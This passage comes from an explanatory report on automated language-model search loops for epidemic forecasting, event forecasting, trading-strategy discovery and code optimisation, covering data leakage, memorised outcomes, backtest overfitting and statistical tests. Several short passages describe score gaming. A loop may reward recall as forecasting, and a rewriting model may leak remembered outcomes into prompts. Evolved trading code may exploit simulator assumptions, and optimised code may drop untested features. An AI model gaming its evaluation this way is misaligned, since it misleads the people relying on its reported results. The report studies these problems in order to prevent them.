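Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*. Their system, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), has a language model rewrite programs to improve a score. It keeps every program it has tried in a tree and chooses which to edit next, favouring programs with high scores and branches it has explored little. ERA can therefore return to an older program when its current edits stop improving the score, which autoresearch can't do.

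One task was to forecast weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories for the current week and the next three. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects such forecasts from dozens of research teams and combines them into an ensemble, which has long been the benchmark. Each forecast gives a range of possible values and is scored with the weighted interval score, which rewards narrow ranges and penalises ranges that miss the actual outcome.

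For each part of the 2024–25 season, ERA chose a model using the previous six weeks and then forecast the weeks that followed. Its average error was 26, against 29 for the CDC ensemble. Aygün and colleagues also had ERA rebuild other teams' methods, combine pairs of them and try ideas from AI research tools. Fourteen of the resulting models beat the ensemble over three weeks in April 2025.

Those three weeks are weak evidence despite including 624 forecasts, because errors in neighbouring weeks and states tend to be correlated. The model that led by 11% over the season did worse than the ensemble in these weeks, with an error of 14.39 against 12.85. The best merged model had an error of 11.63, and this result is less likely to be luck because the model had also ranked second on the earlier validation weeks.

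### A gain that came from revised data

The season-long result had a more serious problem because ERA and the CDC's teams used different data. Hospitals often report late or correct their figures, so the number for a given week can change for months. ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, while the CDC's teams used whatever figures were available each week. If a state first reported 100 admissions and later corrected this to 150, the ensemble started from 100 and ERA from 150.

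Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, obtained ERA's forecasts from its developers and grouped them by how much the latest figure later changed:

| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's error relative to the CDC ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
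| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Where the data were hardly revised, ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week produced 20% of ERA's total lead. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the 11% gain. The table can't prove this on its own, because large revisions may coincide with weeks that are hard to forecast for other reasons. But a generally better model should have had some lead in the first row.

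ERA's rolling-origin test kept the dates in order but still leaked later information, because it used figures corrected after the forecast dates. To prevent this, the evaluator needs a copy of the data as it stood on each forecast date. A later holdout built from corrected figures would have had the same leak.

### A live test in 2025–26

Google's researchers then tested a revised version on outcomes that nobody knew yet. According to Google Research (2026), they began submitting weekly flu forecasts to the CDC's public challenge in November 2025 and added COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) soon afterwards. CDC (2026) lists a forecast from Google's flu model among those submitted for the week of 30 May.

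*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for all three viruses. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) adds that the system had the best average accuracy over the season for each virus.

The sources are not fully independent of Google. Nicholas Reich, who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, is a consultant on Google's project and one of its authors. In April, the RSV ranking was based on Google's internal analysis. But the team had to submit its forecasts before the outcomes were known, and Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier result, call the live performance convincing.

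The live result does not confirm the 11% figure, because Google had changed the method. The 2024–25 model selected a single program for each period, while the new system averages many. Averaging reduces the role of luck, since the forecast no longer depends on whichever program happened to do best in the last few weeks.

### General time series

Aygün and colleagues also tested ERA on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks from seven fields. A model's score is its error divided by that of a simple seasonal forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, so a score below 1 is an improvement. ERA searched separately on 92 of the tasks, trying about 300 programs on each. Together, the best programs from these searches beat every entry on the leaderboard as of 18 May 2025, including large neural networks trained for forecasting.

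In a harder test, ERA had to write one program for all 97 tasks using only basic software libraries. The score fell from 0.82 in the first search to 0.77 in the next and 0.734 in the last, which was competitive on the leaderboard but not the best. A person helped by suggesting a library of public holidays. The final program forecasts the level, trend, seasonal pattern and holiday effects in turn, then corrects for its most recent errors, much as Shin's Run 2 did.

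This benchmark has many more series than Shin had. ERA's searches used validation data, and the researchers kept a separate test set for the final evaluation. But the test outcomes had already happened, and they did not enter the live leaderboard, whose rules and scoring had changed since their experiments. The result is good evidence that ERA can match specialists on a standard benchmark, but weaker evidence that it can do so on future data.

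ERA's advantage over plain repetition also varies with the language model. On a flu task with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the tree search reached a validation error of 72.7, compared with 92.4 for the best of many independent attempts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the errors were 84.6 and 85.0, a difference within the usual variation between runs.

### Tuning the prompts of language-model forecasters

A language model can also forecast directly. It reads a question such as whether a bill will pass by June, often searches the news, and outputs a probability. A loop can edit the model's prompt, search tools or notes from past questions, and score the changes on questions whose answers are known.

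Changing the prompt has had little effect. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested many hand-written and machine-generated prompts. Six appeared to improve the Brier score when tested separately, so a loop that kept any higher-scoring prompt could have accepted all six. A fuller analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models, found only one significant effect, which was that a prompt written by expert forecasters made the forecasts worse.

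Automated search did no better in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026), where an evolutionary method for improving a forecaster's prompt barely changed performance. The researchers also trained the model's weights on resolved questions, but the model learned to answer 50% to everything, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. They attribute this to noise in the outcomes, since a single yes or no reveals little about whether 60% was a good forecast.

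Because of the same noise, small improvements can only be detected with many questions. If the difference between two prompts' Brier scores on one question has a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting an average gain of 0.01 takes about 800 questions, more than many test sets contain.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) had enough questions. Its system wrote 1,499 about future events and resolved them several months later. Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179. Breaking questions into smaller ones improved the score significantly, to 0.132. The paper tested this one strategy rather than picking the winner of a long search, so lucky selection is less of a concern. But the system resolves about 5% of questions wrongly, so even a forecaster who knew every outcome would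 score about 0.05.

Some newer agents learn from outcomes as they arrive. In *Live-Evo*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that methods built for a fixed training and test set become unreliable when conditions change, and their agent keeps updating its stored experience. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026) compared such agents on 216 questions that resolved in early May 2026. The rival agents could learn only from questions that resolved earlier, and the researchers froze them before scoring began. A prompt-tuning loop also needs to learn only from earlier questions and be frozen before it is scored.

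### When the model remembers the answer

A language model learns about past events from its training text. If someone asks a 2026 model who would win a 2024 election, it can answer from memory, even if the prompt tells it to pretend that the year is 2023. Its score on such questions then measures recall as well as forecasting.

A loop can reward better recall as if it were better forecasting. Suppose a model's Brier score averages 0.20 on questions whose outcomes it can't recall and almost 0 on those it can. If it recalls the outcomes of 30% of the questions, its overall score is about 0.14. A new prompt that elicits more background facts might raise that share to 50%, and the score would improve to about 0.10 with no gain in forecasting. That improvement of 0.04 is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst models in the study by Bosse and colleagues. A holdout of other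 questions from the same years would show a similar improvement, because the model can recall outcomes from that period too.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes three main ways to limit what a forecaster can look up. Researchers can ask about events that have not happened yet, provide a fixed collection of older documents, or let the agent search only material published before a chosen date. The paper's benchmark uses the third method, with 287 questions. *Hindcast* (2026), which replays old prediction markets, enforces the date limit in the search system, so the agent can't get around it by ignoring an instruction.

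Date limits on documents don't remove what the model learned in training, so past questions must also cover events after its training data ends. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) used 334 questions from July to September 2024 for this reason. Such questions soon become unsuitable for testing newer models, whose training data may cover those months. The model that rewrites the prompt needs the same check, since it could put outcomes from its own training data into the instructions for an older forecasting model.

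Memory is still a problem when the agent writes forecasting code, but a smaller one. Shin notes that the agent may have known about events in the holdout period, even though the data were not on the computer. The winning rules contain no dates or events, so they could not simply repeat what happened in 2020, but the agent could still have favoured types of rule that it knew had worked well in the holdout period.

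### Which gains last?

More data improves a test only if the forecast errors are not all alike. The 52 states and territories in ERA's test provided many more outcomes than Shin's single growth rate, but one winter wave can cause similar forecast errors in all of them at once. Testing over several seasons therefore adds more information than testing in more places during the same weeks.

Structural breaks, or lasting changes in how a quantity behaves, can make old data misleading. Shin's Run 2 could adjust quickly because it could look back as little as four quarters and corrected for its latest error. *EpiEvolve* (2026) reports a similar benefit from an agent that stores lessons from past COVID-19 waves. Its accuracy averaged 0.629 over five virus variants, against 0.561 for the same model without that memory, and it recovered from a change of variant in two weeks instead of five. Revised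 data could have inflated the agent's much larger lead over the CDC ensemble. The comparison with the version without memory is more reliable because both versions forecast the same past data.

A rule that adjusts quickly to every surprise also reacts to noise. Bracher and Funk also note that models' relative performance can change markedly over time, so Google's first place in one winter is less informative than several good seasons would be.

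Live forecasting keeps later data revisions and remembered outcomes from influencing the results, as long as the team submits every forecast in advance. If the team enters 20 models and reports only the best one, luck can still inflate the reported score. Live tests can also be slow. One as long as Shin's 36-quarter holdout would take nine years, whereas Google's team got new outcomes from every state each week.

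## Can a loop find trading strategies that make money?

Loops easily find trading strategies that look profitable in a backtest. Most of these strategies lose much of their advantage on later data, and few beat simply holding the market. The strongest favourable results come from simulated Bitcoin trading, and the researchers warn that the profits do not transfer directly to live markets.

### The Sharpe ratio

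Most trading studies measure success with the Sharpe ratio, which compares a strategy's average return with how much the return varies from day to day:

```
Sharpe ratio = √252 × (average daily return) / (standard deviation of daily returns)
```

A strategy's annual Sharpe ratio is its average daily return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns, multiplied by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year. Many analysts first subtract the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills. A strategy that averages 0.04% a day with a standard deviation of 1% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. Doubling every position doubles both the average and the standard deviation, so a loop can't raise the ratio just by betting more. For comparison, *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 for a fund that tracked the S&P 500 index of large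 US companies from 2017 to 2025.

The ratio also shows how long it takes to prove that a strategy works. The t-statistic, which counts how many standard errors the average return lies above zero, is

```
t = Sharpe ratio × √(years of data)
```

Researchers usually want a t-statistic of at least 2. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs (2 / 0.6)² years, or about eleven years, of new data before its expected t-statistic reaches 2. Even then, it passes only about half the time, because the measured value is about as likely to fall below 2 as above it. An 80% chance of passing takes about 22 years.

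The measured Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1 over one year, which is larger than the stock market's long-run ratio, and about 3.5 over one month. Firms that make thousands of trades a day can show that their strategies work much sooner, because many small independent bets produce a far higher Sharpe ratio than a few large ones.

### Why backtests mislead

Price patterns are weak, so a search can easily mistake noise for one. In one experiment in *MadEvolve* (Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues, 2026), a loop improved a model that predicts Bitcoin's return over the next ten minutes. On new data, the share of the variation that the model explained rose from 0.17% to 0.91%. That is a large improvement by the standards of the field, but it left more than 99% of the variation unexplained.

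Trading costs can wipe out a small advantage. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reproduction of TradingAgents, a well-known system of cooperating agents, on five stocks over one year. The reproduction's Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

A rising market can make a worthless trading rule look effective. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, tested 232 simple rules on eight funds, and four passed the first stage. All four used the same signal, but some bought after the price had fallen for 20 days and others bought after it had risen for 20 days. The signal carried no information, and the rules passed because buying these funds at almost any time in that period made money. Three of the four went on to the next stage, and all three failed.

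Backtests also leak future information in ways that are easy to overlook. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (0.32%) per trade. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when the backtest used each headline's publication time and traded at the next opening price. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version treated as known before the close.

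A language model may also have memorised what happened in the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is not clearly different from zero.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

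The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of strategies that a search has tried. David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced it in 2014. It first works out how high the best Sharpe ratio would be if none of the strategies had any real merit:

```
threshold = S × K(k)
```

Here k is the number of strategies tried, S is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, and K(k) is the factor from the closer formula for selection luck given earlier. For 100 strategies, K(k) is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53, so the luckiest of 100 worthless strategies has a Sharpe ratio about 2.5 standard deviations above their average of zero. If S is 0.5, the threshold is about 1.27.

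The second step measures how convincingly the winner beats the threshold:

```
deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ( (SR − threshold) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )
```

Here SR and the threshold are daily figures, T is the number of days, and Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve below x. The last square root adjusts for returns that don't follow a bell curve. It matters most for strategies that earn small, steady gains and occasionally lose a lot, since a short backtest may contain few of those losses. For ordinary daily returns this square root is close to 1, and the formula simplifies to Φ((annual Sharpe ratio − annual threshold) × √years).

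The result is a probability, despite its name, and the usual pass mark is 0.95. A strategy tested alone has a threshold of zero, and over five years it passes with a Sharpe ratio of about 0.74. The best of 100 strategies with an S of 0.5 needs about 2.0.

The correction depends on an honest value of k. Someone who tries 100 strategies and reports 10 lowers K(k) from 2.53 to 1.57.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

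A second test asks whether the strategy that wins on one part of the data also does well on the rest. Gençay divides the search period into 16 blocks of time and repeats the contest for every way of choosing half of them:

```
for each of the 12,870 ways to choose 8 of the 16 blocks:
    winner = strategy with the best Sharpe ratio on the chosen blocks
    rank the winner among all strategies on the other 8 blocks

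probability of backtest overfitting = share of cases where the winner ranks in the bottom half
```

If all the strategies are equally good, the winner's rank on the other blocks is random and the result is around 0.5. A value near 0 means the winner also ranks high on the other blocks.

Researchers can run this test before they look at the holdout data, and they need the daily returns of every strategy tried, including the failures. The test measures only how strategies rank against each other, so a strategy can do well on it by staying ahead of a hundred bad ones and still lose money.

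### One hundred strategies from a language model

In August 2026, Gençay applied both tests to strategies written by language models. The agent could not write code, so it built each strategy from a fixed menu of price and volume signals, none of which used future data. The system recorded every strategy the agent tried. The backtest covered large US stocks, chosen each month from those most heavily traded at the time. It deducted commissions, spreads, the effect of the trades on prices and the cost of borrowing shares.

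GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, of which 99 were valid. The system scored them on 2017–2021 and kept 2022–2025 as the holdout. Gençay repeated the search with Claude Sonnet 5:

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2017–2021 | Sharpe ratio, 2022–2025 | Return, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of GPT-4.1's search | 1.69 | 0.18 | +4.7% |
| Best of Claude Sonnet 5's search | 0.44 | −0.33 | −29% |
| Holding all the stocks equally | 1.15 | 0.60 | +40.8% |
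| S&P 500 fund | 0.98 | 0.67 | +51.5% |

GPT-4.1's best strategy traded against recent price moves, using trading volume as a second signal. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.69 was above the threshold of 1.21 for 102 recorded trials, but not by enough to give a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95. By the simplified formula, (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 is 1.07, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86. Reaching 0.95 would have taken a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95.

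The probability of backtest overfitting was only 0.01, so that test gave no warning. The strategy kept its rank among the others, but most of them were losing money. The test was more useful in a separate search over 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, gold, currencies and other assets. There it gave a probability of 0.80, and the Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 to −0.23 on the holdout.

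Five shorter searches with GPT-4.1 did better. Their winners all made money on the holdout, with returns of 26% to 33% and Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the deflated test, and holding the stocks returned more. Human-designed strategies did no better. Gençay's own trading system for gold returned 34% in 2007–2016, then lost 13% in 2017–2025, while gold itself returned 257%.

### A strategy that knew tomorrow's prices

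Gençay also planted a strategy that the agent could not have chosen, which used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 on the search data and 51.5 on the holdout, and it passed both the deflated Sharpe ratio and the probability of backtest overfitting tests. Both tests check whether a result could be luck, but this strategy made its profits by using future data. The holdout contained the same leak, so it could not expose the strategy either.

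A number as extreme as 51.5 would make any trader suspicious, but a smaller leak, such as Wang's evening headlines, can produce a believable profit and pass the same tests. Leaks have to be prevented by controlling the data that the backtest supplies, which is why Gençay removed future information from the agent's options instead of telling the agent to avoid it.

Over the nine years from 2017 to 2025, an S&P 500 fund and an equal holding of the 39 funds both met Gençay's standard for certifying a strategy, which requires the 95% confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio to lie above zero. The length of the period mattered, because a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 gives a t-statistic of 2.1 over nine years but only 1.4 over four.

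An investment can meet this standard without having been chosen skilfully, because the standard tests only whether it made money beyond what chance explains. A portfolio with random weights returned 23% over the same nine years and narrowly missed certification, with an interval from −0.06 to 1.18.

### A holdout that opens once

Zhang's system starts from autoresearch but takes the decision to keep a strategy away from any single score. The language model fills in a short form that describes a trade, using a fixed vocabulary, and ordinary code tests it. The process has three stages:

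1. **Discovery.** The loop tries a limited number of ideas, typically 50, and refuses near-copies of earlier ones. Each idea must pass every one of a list of checks, such as making a profit after costs, surviving higher costs and having enough trades.
2. **Validation.** At most three survivors face the same kind of checks on later data.
3. **Holdout.** A person may open the final period once. The system writes a permanent record before it reads the data, so even a crash uses up the attempt.

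Zhang reports about two dozen campaigns on options, shares, cryptocurrency and prediction markets. Most found nothing. In the clearest case, the model proposed a trade in options on a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index. The trade was to sell options on Mondays and Tuesdays that insured against a fall in the fund that day, and to buy cheaper ones to limit the possible loss, so it earned a small fee on most days and lost money when the market fell sharply.

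| | Discovery | Validation | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Jan 2024 – Aug 2025 | Aug 2025 – Feb 2026 | Feb – Aug 2026 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |
| Profit per trade (% of the largest possible payout) | 5.69 | 4.82 | 0.52 |
| Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |

A loop that relied on its validation score would have accepted this rule. The rule came from the model's thirteenth run, so the true number of trials was larger than the count for that run. It still made money on the holdout and passed eight of the nine checks, but it lost money in one half of the period, and Zhang rejected it.

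The holdout was only six months long. If the Sharpe ratios are annualised, the holdout's ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. That makes a true value near 3 unlikely. A modest advantage is still possible, but six months of data can't confirm it.

### What survived, and what the checks missed

Two of Zhang's findings met the standards set in advance. Stocks with an unusually large share of their trading away from public exchanges tended to do worse over the next 1, 5 and 20 days, in every year from 2021 to 2026. The second finding came from a failed prediction that stocks that fell sharply for reasons specific to them would keep falling. They didn't, but the stocks that fell most on days when the whole market crashed tended to recover. Zhang presents both findings as patterns in the data, not as strategies ready to trade.

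A third result came close. Selling the same kind of one-day insurance on an S&P 500 fund every day made money 95% of the time before costs, and little of the profit came from the market's general rise. The worst losses came on the first day of sudden market shocks, which nothing in the previous day's data predicted. The profit looks like payment for bearing that risk, but the period had too few shocks to show whether the payment is large enough.

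The checks also let several errors through, and each one led Zhang to add a rule:

- **A rising market.** An overnight options trade passed every validation check with a Sharpe ratio of 2.27, but 56% of its profit came from the index going up. Zhang now subtracts the effect of the market's own move for this kind of trade.
- **A signal from the future.** The only pass among 138 ideas for a cryptocurrency prediction market used trading volume from the same period whose outcome it was predicting.
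- **Guessed costs.** One strategy reached the holdout before anyone had properly measured what its trades would cost. It failed, and the holdout was gone. Measuring costs now comes first.
- **A lost specification.** The exact description of the Nasdaq rule was missing when the time came to open its holdout. Zhang rebuilt it and checked that it reproduced the earlier scores before continuing.

Zhang found these errors by examining strategies that had passed the checks, which shows how much a fixed list depends on someone having already seen each problem.

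### A Bitcoin loop modelled on the same idea

Kvasiuk and colleagues report the best results. Their main system, MadEvolve, works like AlphaEvolve, with several language models editing a population of trading programs. They also built a simpler loop, similar to autoresearch. In each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the history of attempts and rewrote the code that decides how much Bitcoin to hold, the code that sets the price of each order, or both. A script ran a backtest on 2024 data and kept the change if the profit rose. The holdout period was January to October 2025.

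| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 | Profit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 4.81 | 3.82 | $47,000 |
| Simple loop, 200 rounds | 4.91 | 3.54 | $340,000 |
| MadEvolve, order prices only | 6.49 | 5.12 | $1,205,000 |
| MadEvolve, forecasts and trading together | 8.85 | 5.65 | $724,000 |

The simple loop multiplied profit by seven on both periods. However, the strategy it found had a slightly lower Sharpe ratio on the holdout than the starting strategy, and its trading volume in 2024 was nine times as large, so much of the extra profit may have come from larger bets. When the researchers repeated the search with a slightly different prompt, profit on the holdout rose by only 44%.

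MadEvolve's gains are harder to dismiss. Its Sharpe ratios also rose on the holdout, and the researchers calculate that enlarging the starting strategy's trades would have earned less than the evolved strategies did. Over nine months, a Sharpe ratio of 5.65 gives a t-statistic of about 5, far higher than luck would produce in a few hundred trials.

The larger doubt is about the simulator, which fills every order completely at the requested price as soon as the market price passes it. Its prices also combine several exchanges, so nobody could have traded at exactly those prices. The starting strategy used only three averages of recent returns, yet it had a Sharpe ratio of 3.82 on the holdout, more than four times that of the S&P 500 fund. This suggests that the simulator overstates performance. A loop that optimises orders in it may produce strategies that exploit its assumptions, and the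 holdout can't reveal this because it uses the same simulator. Kvasiuk and colleagues included an estimate of the effect of large trades on prices, but they say that their results do not directly transfer to live trading.

A single final score is even less informative. Readers can't calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio from the blended score of rahul's open trading loop, because they would need the strategy's returns and the spread of Sharpe ratios across all the trials.

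One of the Bitcoin experiments also shows why a better forecast may not make money. Under the original trading rules, the model that explained 0.91% of the variation on new data lost $27,000 in 2025, while the weaker model made $47,000. The better model's forecasts were about five times as large, so the old rules placed bets of the wrong size. After the researchers retuned eight settings for each model, the better model made $235,000 and the weaker one $103,000.

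### Rewriting a trader's prompt every week

A loop can also edit an agent that trades directly. In Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveTrade*, an agent divides its money among 15 large US stocks and cash each day. After every five trading days, a second call to the same model reads the results and rewrites the agent's prompt. No test decides whether to keep the new prompt, so this is a looser procedure than autoresearch, but every prompt trades on days that come after it was written. These are the returns over six separate months, the first three with GPT-5-mini and the others with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

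| Month | Rewritten prompt | Same tools, fixed prompt | Holding all 15 stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | +5.1% | +3.3% | +4.1% |
| April 2025 | −6.6% | −4.7% | −2.5% |
| September 2025 | +6.8% | +4.9% | +5.8% |
| November 2025 | −1.1% | −2.2% | +0.1% |
| February 2026 | +2.9% | +2.3% | +0.2% |
| April 2026 | +3.7% | +4.7% | +9.2% |

The rewritten prompts beat the fixed prompt in four of the months and holding the stocks in three. The monthly returns add up to about 11% for the rewritten prompts, 8% for the fixed prompt and 17% for holding the stocks. The biggest shortfall came in April 2026, when the agent with the rewritten prompts kept 40% of its money in cash during a strong rise.

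Kim and colleagues ran each test three times, which shows how much the results vary because of the model's randomness. It does not reduce the uncertainty from having only about 20 trading days in each month. In January 2025, the rewritten prompts had a Sharpe ratio of 5.12 and the fixed prompt had 2.87. Even if the two portfolios' daily returns had a correlation of 0.9, that difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so the advantage over the fixed prompt is plausible but unproven.

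### A sealed year of Chinese share prices

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran a more demanding test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model wrote a program that ranks about 3,000 Chinese stocks using records of individual orders and trades. The model could test up to five versions on data from 2022–2023 before submitting one. The evaluator then simulated buying the 75 highest-ranked stocks, charged realistic costs and measured the result on 2024 data, which the loop had no access to.

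Nine models at different levels of reasoning effort made 38 submissions. Thirteen made money, and one beat the market, with a return of 18.4% against 17.1%. With 38 attempts, one narrow win is weak evidence of skill. The comparison is slightly unfair to the submissions, however, because the market figure includes no trading costs.

The researchers also had each model write a program without any feedback. Feedback raised the average score, which combines return with other measures, by 10.36 points on the research years and 5.67 on the sealed year, so a little over half the improvement carried over. But only four of the nine models earned a higher return on the sealed year with feedback than without it.

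Many of the programs could rank stocks to some extent. For six of the nine models, the best returns came from stocks in the second or third tenth of the ranking, but the evaluator bought only those at the very top. An average measure of forecasting skill did not show this problem.

The highest-scoring program, from GPT-6 Astra, did well by staying out of the market. After its first three versions, the model added a rule to hold cash unless the typical stock had risen over both the past 5 and the past 20 trading days. This rule helped the program avoid a fall of about 30% in early 2024. The program held cash on three-quarters of all days and gained 10.7% over the year, less than the market. The year included only one such crash, which isn't enough to tell whether the rule would work again. The sealed data were hidden from the loop, but models released in 2026 may have learned about the 2024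 crash in training.

Kepler-1, a proprietary strategy from the company behind the benchmark, gained 93% over the same year. This suggests that far more profit was available than the models found, but the paper does not describe how the company developed Kepler-1 or how many versions it tried.

### Skill or market exposure?

An agent that owns shares while the market rises makes money without any skill. Wang separates the two by comparing an agent's daily returns with those of the market and of three common investment styles:

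```
return above Treasury bills = alpha
    + a × market + b × small companies + c × growth companies + d × recent winners + noise
```

The numbers a to d measure the agent's exposures, which an investor could buy cheaply through index funds. Alpha is the return that these exposures don't explain, so it is the part that could reflect skill.

Wang ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times on US stocks, over the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Exposures accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Compared with random replacements from the same industry, the agents' stock choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill.

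A single run could not have detected moderate skill, because its alpha had a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year. The average alpha over all runs is stronger evidence. Its 95% interval runs from −4.7% to +0.1%, so these agents are unlikely to have a sizeable advantage, although the test did not include the larger models in Quant-Arena.

Changing the prompts of Wang's trading agents mainly affected how much they invested, not which stocks they chose. These agents did not learn from a loop, but the result suggests that in a rising market, a loop that scores prompts by profit will tend to keep the ones that make agents invest the most. Luck also distorts the scores. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026.

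Live trading removes the problem of future information. Zhang cites Barton and colleagues, who recorded two fleets of language-model agents for six months and found no sign that either fleet could predict which way prices would move. Zhang also cites Chen and Pu, who logged a model's daily stock scores in real time and reported that the scores predicted returns. Chen and Pu's result is encouraging for language models as forecasters, but they did not test whether a loop can improve a strategy.

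### How good is the published evidence?

Many papers report much better results than these. Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 91 papers on trading with language models, 75 of which included a trading test. Zhang fixed the questions and the analysis before starting:

| Feature of the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Deducted no trading costs | 51% of 75 papers |
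| Estimated costs from market data | 9% of 75 papers |
| Median length of the test | 12 months |
| Corrected for the number of strategies tried | 9% of 75 papers |
| Combined costs, protection from leaked information and a count of trials | 5 papers |

In 51 papers, the model's training data might have included the test period, and 50 of those had no effective protection against this. Another 23 papers reported a number of trials without correcting for it, but in 13 of them the trials were repeated runs of one strategy, so the number doesn't show how many strategies the researchers tried.

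Only 13 papers gave a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, and the median was 2.0. Over a 12-month test, a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 corresponds to a t-statistic of 2, which would be reasonable evidence for one strategy chosen in advance but poor evidence for the best of many that were tried.

Language models coded the papers for the audit, and Zhang sells research tools in this field. To limit errors, a script checked that every quotation appeared in its paper, and a second coding of 18 papers agreed with the first on at least 89% of judgements in each category reported. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 18 hand-picked studies. None of these studies fully documented when information became available, what the model might remember, how the researchers chose the stocks, what trading cost or how they selected the final version.

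Poor reporting does not mean that a strategy fails. But Gençay notes that the reported advantages of published strategies shrank substantially when other researchers retested them across two decades and more than 100 stocks and funds.

### What the failures do not prove

Strict tests also reject good strategies. In Gençay's search, the best strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 over five years to pass. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0, better than the S&P 500 fund's, would reach that only about 2% of the time. Time-series momentum, a well-documented strategy that holds assets which have been rising, returned 55% over nine years in the same study but had a t-statistic of only 1.5. Some of Zhang's tests were even shorter, including one with 46 days of data.

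The systems also had few options to search. Gençay's agents could use only price and volume signals, and in the main experiment they searched large US stocks, which thousands of professionals already study. Zhang's system is limited to ideas that its form can express. These limits make leaks and accidental discoveries less likely, but they also exclude the unusual data and methods where an advantage might remain.

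Gençay's main searches used GPT-4.1, and Zhang's standard set-up uses a small model that runs on a local computer. Stronger models may propose better ideas, but Quant-Arena's results suggest that a stronger model alone is not enough with five attempts and two years of data.

Trading firms have little reason to publish a loop that works, because competitors who copied its strategies would reduce the profits. They also have little reason to publish one that failed, so their silence is not evidence that such loops work or that they fail.

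## Can a loop improve code against a test suite?

A loop can make working software much faster, and the speedup is easier to check than a trading profit. False reports of a speedup usually come from a test suite that didn't cover what the new code broke, or a timer that didn't measure all of the work.

### Why code is the easiest case

Gençay had four years of holdout prices and could get more only by waiting. An engineer testing a sorting program can generate a million new lists in minutes and check with certainty whether each result is in order. Running times vary, but the engineer can repeat a measurement as often as the budget allows.

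When an engineer is speeding up an existing program, the old version also provides the right answers. The engineer gives both versions the same input and compares the outputs. By contrast, the shop with the email prompt has to pay staff to label every new example, and a forecaster has to wait for the outcome.

The usual set-up treats the tests as a condition and uses speed or memory as the score:

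```
for each candidate:
    run the test suite
    if any test fails:                            discard
    else if the benchmark beats the best so far:  keep
    else:                                         discard
```

Goodhart's law still applies to whatever the tests leave out, as it did to Langfuse's skill, because dropping an untested feature often saves time.

### Lütke's loop on Liquid

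Liquid is Shopify's open-source template language. A template is web-page text with slots for things like a product's name and price. Liquid parses the template to find the slots, then renders the page by filling them in. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, created Liquid in 2005 using the programming language Ruby.

In March 2026, Lütke gave an agent an instruction file and a script that ran Liquid's tests and a benchmark. The benchmark ran a real Shopify theme on realistic data and recorded the time and the number of objects created in memory. According to DEV Community, the loop tested each edit first and discarded any that failed without timing it. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, credits much of the success to Liquid's 974 unit tests.

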